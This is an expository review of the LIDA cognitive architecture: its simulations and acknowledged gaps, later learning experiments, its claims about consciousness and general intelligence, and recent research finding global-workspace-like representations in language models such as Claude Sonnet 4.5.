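When people look for two letters in a rapid stream of digits, they often miss the second letter if it appears 200–500 milliseconds after the first, a lapse psychologists call the attentional blink. They usually catch the second letter if no digit separates it from the first, or if it comes much later.

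LIDA's agent reproduced the attentional blink. This was harder than matching a single average, because the agent had to miss some letters and catch others depending on their timing. To do this, it relied on the assumption that attention draws on a limited resource, which runs down when the agent attends to a target and takes about 400 milliseconds to recover. The group matched this recovery time to a brain system that releases the chemical norepinephrine. The assumption has some independent support, but it also builds the blink's approximate length into the model.

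The same idea appears in the general model as the refractory period that follows a very strong broadcast, and Franklin and colleagues cite the blink study for it in the tutorial. This makes the idea easier to test, because if a strong broadcast of any kind weakens the coalitions that follow, a sudden loud noise should also make people miss a letter that appears soon afterwards.

Many other models reproduce the basic attentional blink, including one built on ACT-R, an older cognitive architecture from John Anderson's group. Franklin and colleagues argue that LIDA can explain more of the related findings. For example, people are more likely to catch an emotionally charged second target, and standard ACT-R has no emotional processing. LIDA's software had none either, so this advantage was limited to the conceptual model.

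Together, the simulations show that an agent with LIDA's basic cycle can perform simple timed tasks at roughly human speed. They are weak evidence for the global workspace itself, since simpler or rival explanations also fit each result. The blink agent also needed its own recovery time, so the four experiments did not meet the original aim of finding one set of timings that works for every task.

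### The developers' list of weaknesses

Franklin and colleagues said it was unfeasible to compare LIDA's few results with those of ACT-R, a competing architecture. ACT-R had about 30 years of simulations behind it, and its developers had used it to predict patterns of brain activity in people solving algebra problems.

Franklin's group listed LIDA's main shortcomings, starting with the lack of any software for thinking that takes many cycles, such as reasoning and deliberation. They called this kind of thinking the major strength of ACT-R and Soar, two long-established rival architectures. LIDA also had no model of language, though researchers had built one in each of those rivals. Very little work had gone into causality and probability, which the group considered important for robots. LIDA's software had no metacognition, although Ron Sun's CLARION architecture did. The group had also implemented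 and verified only a small part of the conceptual model.

Franklin and colleagues replied, fairly, that the first version of the Framework was less than two years old. But IDA, the much older program it replaced, had already included voluntary decisions and a form of metacognition, so for a time the new software could do less in these areas. The group had added IDA's metacognition by attaching a radically different architecture, and it wanted a properly integrated version for LIDA.

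By 2016 the five-year-old Framework still did not implement voluntary decisions, alarms or emotions. The group's main attempt at reasoning over many cycles was Medical Agent X, which was meant to read a patient's records, list the possible causes of an illness and plan how to narrow them down. In the tutorial, Franklin and colleagues describe it as still under development, with programmers supplying the medical knowledge by hand at first. The University of Memphis publication list has no titles about the project after 2014.

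Some researchers outside the group also used the design. The tutorial mentions work on navigation by a virtual robot and on a management support system for businesses. But the group's only completed agent with a real-world task was IDA, which predates LIDA.

### Which gaps later work closed

Madl, Franklin and colleagues made steady progress on spatial memory. They published several papers, including one in 2016 on making it suitable for real-world use and one in 2018 on spatial memory in brains and robots.

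Progress on language was smaller. In 2014 the group described its simulated vervet monkey as a first step, and in 2018 Ait Khayi and Franklin published a paper on learning the meaning of vervet alarm calls. Each alarm call signals one kind of danger, so an agent that learns it gains something like the meaning of a word, without any grammar.

The fullest later tests of learning come from Kugele (2023), in *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Franklin. Kugele rebuilt LIDA's perception around variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress an input into a short code and then try to rebuild the input from it. In this design each sense has its own network, and perceptual memory recognises things by comparing their codes. Training balances two aims:

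score = E[log p(x|z)] − β · D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the input and z is its code. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding of the input. The second measures how far the codes depart from a simple standard distribution, and β sets its weight. A β above 1 makes the network more likely to store features such as size and brightness separately, but it makes the rebuilt images less accurate.

Kugele trained one such network, with β set to 1.2, on 60,000 small, unlabelled grey images of clothing, then compared the codes for 250 images, 25 from each of ten categories. On average, an image activated others in its own category more strongly than it activated images in different categories. Pullovers, coats and shirts partly activated one another, while ankle boots activated only other footwear. The rebuilt images lacked details such as buttons and stripes, but the network still recognised them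 when Kugele fed them back in.

This gave LIDA a way to recognise things without hand-written nodes. However, the network groups images by appearance, and Kugele notes that the system has no mechanism for forming general categories from individual examples. The experiment also did not test LIDA's theory that all learning follows from a conscious broadcast, because Kugele trained the network in the ordinary way on a stored set of images.

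A separate experiment tested procedural learning on a row of slot machines. An agent had to sit down at a machine, pay one credit and pull the lever, and a win returned two credits. It had to stand up before changing machines. The agent began with only the basic actions and built-in feelings about winning, losing and paying, and it had to discover which sequences of actions paid off. Each run allowed 25,000 actions, and Kugele ran 30 trials for each number of machines.

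When the machines' chances of winning ranged evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, agents won about 80 per cent of their games, compared with 50 per cent for random choice. Kugele describes a typical run with eight machines, in which the agent settled on the best one after about 1,460 steps. By the end of the run, it had added 69 schemes to the 11 it started with. With four machines, agents favoured the best one in 97 per cent of trials. With 64 machines, they did so in only 17 per cent, although the best machine's chance of winning was then just about one percentage point higher than the next best's.

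In a harder version, one machine paid out 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent. With 64 machines, the median agent did no better than chance, and doubling the number of actions hardly helped. Kugele concluded that the agents stopped exploring too soon.

These agents learned skills from experience and were motivated by feelings, which addressed two of the largest gaps in the software. But the task was simple, and Kugele compared the results with random choice and perfect play, not with standard learning algorithms. Kugele had built mainly procedural memory and action selection for the experiment, so it provides little evidence about the competition for consciousness.

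Kugele also designed an agent to combine perception, action and deliberation. It would first learn how shapes look when it turns and moves them, then decide whether two shapes match by rotating one in its imagination. In a simple version of LIDA's voluntary decision-making, a timer would limit how long it looked for a match. Kugele built most of the perception system but never fully connected it to the modules that learn and choose actions. The dissertation describes LIDA's implementation as "far from complete".

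### After Franklin's death

Kugele finished the dissertation in May 2023 and dedicated it partly to Franklin, who had died earlier that year. A new member had joined the examining committee late in the process, when Franklin's health failed. The University of Memphis list has three other papers from 2023. Daqi Dong wrote two alone, both about enabling an agent to describe its conscious contents to others. Such reports would help test LIDA, because researchers could compare them with the content the agent had actually broadcast. Hölken, Kugele, Newen and Franklin wrote the third, on how LIDA could model a sense of self.

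The list has no entries after 2023. Former members may have continued the work elsewhere without adding to the list, so the gap does not prove that development has stopped.

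## The claims about consciousness and general intelligence

None of LIDA's simulations tested whether it was conscious or could become generally intelligent, and Franklin's group relied on argument for those claims. The group first left open whether IDA was conscious, then made a fairly bold case for conscious machines in 2009, and in 2014 again declined to commit.

### What the group claimed about consciousness

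Around 2001, Franklin asked whether IDA was sentient. He noted that it had no self, was not self-conscious and did not report its "experiences", though he thought programmers could add all of these.

In the last paragraph of "IDA: A Conscious Artifact?" (2003), reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Franklin quotes* (2009), Franklin cited Harvey's remark that the missing ingredient in phenomenal consciousness is "merely a change in attitude in us, the observers". Franklin expected software agents and robots to become so capable and communicative that people would assume they were conscious, and the issue would stop mattering. This is a prediction about what people will believe, and it gives no reason to think the machines would have experiences. It also does not depend on Global Workspace Theory, because a fluent program without a global workspace could convince people that it was conscious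 just as well.

In 2007 Franklin and colleagues presented LIDA as "a working model of, and theoretical foundation for, machine consciousness". They hypothesised that the broadcast corresponds to phenomenal consciousness in humans, but did not say whether it does in LIDA. "Working" was an overstatement, because they described deliberation and voluntary action as implemented, yet the group still classed both as conceptual in 2014. In 2007 they did acknowledge other gaps, including metacognition and "perhaps a half-dozen senses of self".

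The titles in the University of Memphis list became bolder over the next two years. "A Phenomenally Conscious Robot?" appeared in a philosophy newsletter in 2008, with a short companion piece, "Quod Erat Demonstrandum", in the same issue. In 2009 Baars and Franklin published "Consciousness is computational", and Ramamurthy and Franklin wrote about architectures that would support both functional and phenomenal consciousness in machines.

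Franklin, D'Mello, Baars and Ramamurthy argued that year that close similarities between species suggest all mammals are conscious. If so, they asked, why should consciousness not extend to artificial systems that "process information in much the same way"? The University at Buffalo page also quotes this argument.

The argument depends on which similarities between humans and other mammals matter. Other mammals share both our ways of processing information and our kind of brain tissue. The compiler of the Buffalo page objected on these grounds, citing Freeman's view that phenomenal consciousness comes from neuropil, the dense tangle of nerve fibres and synapses between cell bodies. Studying mammals cannot show whether consciousness depends on the processing or the tissue, because mammals always have both.

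By 2014 Franklin's group claimed only functional consciousness for LIDA. That is much easier to defend than a claim that LIDA has experiences, because anyone can check whether a program has a broadcast that guides learning and action, while there is no agreed test for experience in a machine.

### Does LIDA meet the conditions for consciousness?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make two objections to earlier programs such as CMattie and IDA. Researchers in this tradition generally did not state and defend the conditions that GWT sets for consciousness, so it is hard to tell whether their programs had a global workspace. The programs were also very simple, and extending their abilities would have meant substantially changing their architecture.

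To meet the need for explicit conditions, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose their own. On their reading of GWT, a system is phenomenally conscious if and only if it satisfies all four of these:

1. It contains modules that work in parallel.
2. Representations from the modules compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck, and both the modules and the current state of the workspace influence the result.
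3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, partly to make them more coherent.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

Conceptual LIDA's parallel modules and wide broadcast fit Global Workspace Theory. The competition between its coalitions also fits, since the activity of their contents and the agent's current goal both affect which coalition wins.

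It is unclear whether LIDA meets the manipulation requirement. Its global workspace holds coalitions and picks a winner, but structures are built by codelets in the situational model, which the LIDA group regards as preconscious. LIDA therefore seems to fail if only the global workspace counts. Counting the situational model as well would let LIDA pass, but it would also contradict LIDA's own account. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that a representation is conscious when the workspace of a conscious system is manipulating it, so structures that never win a broadcast would be conscious too. A defender could reply that codelets also work on the contents of past broadcasts, and that only this later work should count.

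All this concerns LIDA on paper. The button-pressing agent had no structure-building codelets at all.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simple system of five neurons. Two detect inputs, one controls entry to a "workspace", one processes what enters, and one moves a robotic limb. With a few more neurons, this system might satisfy all four conditions, yet it is hard to believe it would be conscious. They therefore consider what else consciousness might require, such as the ability to think or to tell which changes the system itself caused.

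LIDA has the beginnings of this last ability, because an expectation codelet monitors the result of each action. It is also meant to model a whole mind, so in principle new abilities should not require a new architecture. But the group never built an agent broad enough to show this, and the agents it did build are open to the same objection as IDA.

Another objection applies even to a complete LIDA. Psychologists developed GWT by comparing conscious and unconscious processes in people who are already conscious. That comparison may explain why one thought is conscious and another is not, but it does not show that anything with a global workspace is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic to this objection too, but point out that it applies to any theory of consciousness that researchers developed without machines in mind.

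### The case for LIDA as a foundation for AGI

Franklin proposed LIDA as a basis for AGI at a workshop in 2006 and in "A Foundational Architecture for Artificial General Intelligence" the next year. He thought it could serve both as a design for an AGI and as a common framework for comparing other designs. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel used the framework to write a list of questions, which he, Franklin and two other researchers answered about their own systems.

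The best technical argument is that an agent with broad knowledge needs a way to select what is relevant, because it cannot consider everything it knows each time it acts. Franklin and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that classical planning programs assume every possible step is always available for consideration. In LIDA, only the schemes that match the broadcast respond. When a problem is unfamiliar, each cycle can bring in another piece of the solution. The group also expected a LIDA agent to go through a developmental period, as an infant does, and form its own concepts, so it would not depend on hand-entered knowledge as IDA did.

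Broadcasting is a sensible way to approach the problem of relevance. But an idea from a distant field may share no features with the problem it would solve, so the agent would first need to notice the analogy. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in how codelets build structures before the broadcast.

In *Conceptual Commitments of the LIDA Model of Cognition* (2014), Franklin, Strain and colleagues argued that anyone who wants to model a whole mind cannot wait for researchers to agree about perception, memory, attention and learning. They recommended adopting tentative hypotheses, or "conceptual commitments", that connect these functions, and offered LIDA's own to start a discussion about which ones AGI needs.

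Six commentaries followed in *Conceptual Commitments of AGI Systems* (Dindo, Marshall and colleagues, 2014), with a response by Strain and Franklin. John Laird wrote about the commitments of his own architecture, Soar, while Antonio Chella focused on LIDA's commitment to consciousness. Travis Wiltshire and colleagues asked whether LIDA agents would be socially interactive. An exchange like this can make assumptions explicit, but choosing between them requires working systems, and few were based on LIDA.

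Kugele and Franklin (2020), in *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, argued that a generally intelligent system will probably need three properties:

- **Autonomy:** it pursues its own agenda, as in Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. A program that learns by trial and error to maximise a reward qualifies, but one that acts at random does not.
- **Cognition:** it can think about things other than its immediate inputs and outputs, as in planning or remembering. They counted IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy*, but not a thermostat.
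- **Intentionality:** it can connect its internal representations to things in the world. Someone who tried to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would only ever get from one meaningless symbol to another.

They supported each requirement with examples of human disorders, suggesting that people with reduced autonomy may lose interest in activities, those with reduced cognitive abilities may be impulsive, and those with reduced intentionality may be delusional. This is weak evidence because damage to a human mind shows what human minds depend on, and a mind with a different design might depend on something else.

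The requirements are still plausible, but they give little support to LIDA in particular. Kugele and Franklin mention neither LIDA nor a global workspace, and their examples of autonomous and cognitive systems include programs with quite different designs. Their example of a system without intentionality was BERT, a 2018 language model that learned only from text, and they wrote that it would also need experiences such as images and sounds. Later models have such inputs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention GPT-4, which accepts images, and Google's PaLM-E, which has controlled a mobile robot.

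### A workspace that nobody designed

The case for LIDA conflates three claims about a global workspace: that it is useful for general intelligence, that general intelligence requires it, and that engineers must design it in. Language models offer a way to test these claims, because they can do far more than any LIDA agent and their designers did not give them a global workspace.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for one in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer until it can predict the next word. The researchers wanted to find the parts of this list that the model could put into words if the occasion arose. They calculated how a small change at one layer affects the last layer:

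J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

Here h(layer, t) is the list of numbers at a given layer and position in the text, and h(final, t′) is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 texts filters out effects peculiar to one context. Multiplying a list from the middle of the model by J, then applying the model's usual step for scoring words, ranks the words the model is disposed to produce. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens, and they call the states that combine only a few of these word-related patterns the J-space.

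The researchers had searched only for content the model could report, but that content was also important in its reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several of the experiments. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space. In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then answered "Bonjour" when asked for the local word for "hello" and "Franc" when asked for the currency before the euro, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

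Gurnee and colleagues found that with the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In a narrower test, Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to either name the country it implied or deliberately name a different one. Removing "France" from the early J-space layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. This resembles GWT's division between automatic processes and those that need consciousness.

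Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that Claude has every feature described by GWT. They found no obviously separate input processors, and the broadcast happens in a single pass through the layers, whereas the brain's workspace relies on signals that loop back. They also leave open whether content enters the J-space through a process like the brain's sudden ignition. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, since a conversation does not change its long-term connections.

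| Feature | LIDA's conceptual model | J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The group designed it | It emerged in training |
| Specialised processors | Separate modules and codelets | No obvious separation |
| Entry | The most active coalition wins | Some competition; ambiguous input can settle abruptly on one reading |
| Capacity | One coalition per broadcast | About 25 word-sized concepts, forming roughly six ideas |
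| Feedback over time | Earlier broadcasts affect later cycles | Words already written affect later ones |
| Lasting memory of events | Yes | No |
| Self-monitoring | Planned | Early signs |

Dehaene and Naccache judge machine consciousness by whether information is globally available and whether the system monitors itself. They see evidence of the first in Claude and preliminary signs of the second, such as the word "damn" appearing in the J-space after Claude failed to suppress a thought. They treat consciousness as nothing more than these functions and expect the puzzle of subjective experience to disappear once science explains them. Someone who rejects that premise can accept every experimental result and still deny that Claude experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache also have a stake in the result because they are leading proponents of the neuronal workspace theory. They discussed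 the work with Anthropic's team while it was in progress, and some later experiments followed their suggestions.

The origin of the J-space matters most for AGI. If training can produce a workspace, engineers do not have to design one, which removes a major reason to start from an architecture like LIDA. The suppression results also support the claim that a workspace is useful, but they do not show that it is necessary, because one system may come to rely on a part that another could do without. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and machines may converge on a workspace because it is a universal solution to flexible processing. That is possible, but these models learn from human language, so it is not very surprising that they reason with content they could put into words.

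### Having a workspace and using it

A system with a built-in workspace may not use it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) tests this with small networks that answer questions such as "Where is the football?" In the main design, one module has information about who holds each object, another has information about where each person is, and the two can communicate only through a workspace.

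Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers take a message from a second situation, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen, and insert it into the first. The answer then reveals what the receiving module does with the message:

- "Room" means that it ignored the message.
- "Kitchen" means that it relayed an answer the other module had already worked out.
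- "Hospital" means that it learned from the message that Bill has the football, then looked up Bill's location in its own memory.

Only the last is the kind of use GWT describes. Switching off the workspace cannot distinguish that use from relaying, because both would fail.

In He and Wu's four main models, the inserted message produced the "hospital" type of answer in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without it. The message worked by changing which record the receiver looked up, much as LIDA's broadcast is supposed to recruit relevant schemes. But training data made two other models with identical architecture behave differently. One relayed the answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the message with its own knowledge in all 512.

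In another design, one module could read all the facts. Two models with this design answered every test question correctly, including the half that required combining facts, but their modules hardly used the broadcast. Blocking the broadcast left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and inserting a different broadcast changed no answers. A broadcast between modules was not necessary, at least on this simple task.

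The result is a problem for the view that a broadcast is enough to make a system functionally conscious. LIDA's design requires procedural memory to combine the broadcast with its stored schemes, but in the button-pressing agent this meant only matching "green" to a hand-written scheme.

He and Wu say the natural next step is to apply their test to the representations that Gurnee and colleagues found. The language swap already provides similar evidence. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" led Claude to answer "Bonjour" to one question and "Franc" to another, so it was probably combining the new content with its own knowledge rather than just passing on a finished answer.

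### Adding a workspace to language models

Engineers can also build a workspace around a language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent records its observations, beliefs and plans in one long text file. The agent retrieves entries by importance, recency and relevance, and a language model uses them to decide what to do. Because everything enters the same file, nothing has to compete for a place in it.

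Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose one module for perceptions, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans. In their example, a competition periodically admits the ten most salient perceptions and the 40 highest-ranked beliefs, desires and plans to a central workspace. The workspace then makes plans, chooses actions and sends the results back to the modules. This is close to LIDA's cycle, but a language model supplies the knowledge that LIDA's programmers had to enter by hand.

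They argue that such an agent would be no harder to build than Park's, but they describe it only on paper and report no gains in performance. They designed it to satisfy GWT's conditions for consciousness rather than to be more capable.

The evidence is better for workspaces that networks learn to use. He and Wu cite several earlier projects in which trained workspaces helped with coordination, generalisation, and transfer to new tasks. They also trained eight models in which one module could have worked out the whole answer alone, but all eight still combined information through the workspace in 97 per cent of cases. A built-in workspace can therefore be useful even when a system has another way to solve the problem, although these were small networks doing an artificial task.

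A designed architecture could also give a language model like Claude the lasting memory its network lacks. LIDA, for example, has separate stores for recent and long-term events. But an agent can have such a memory without a global workspace, as Park's agents did with their text files.
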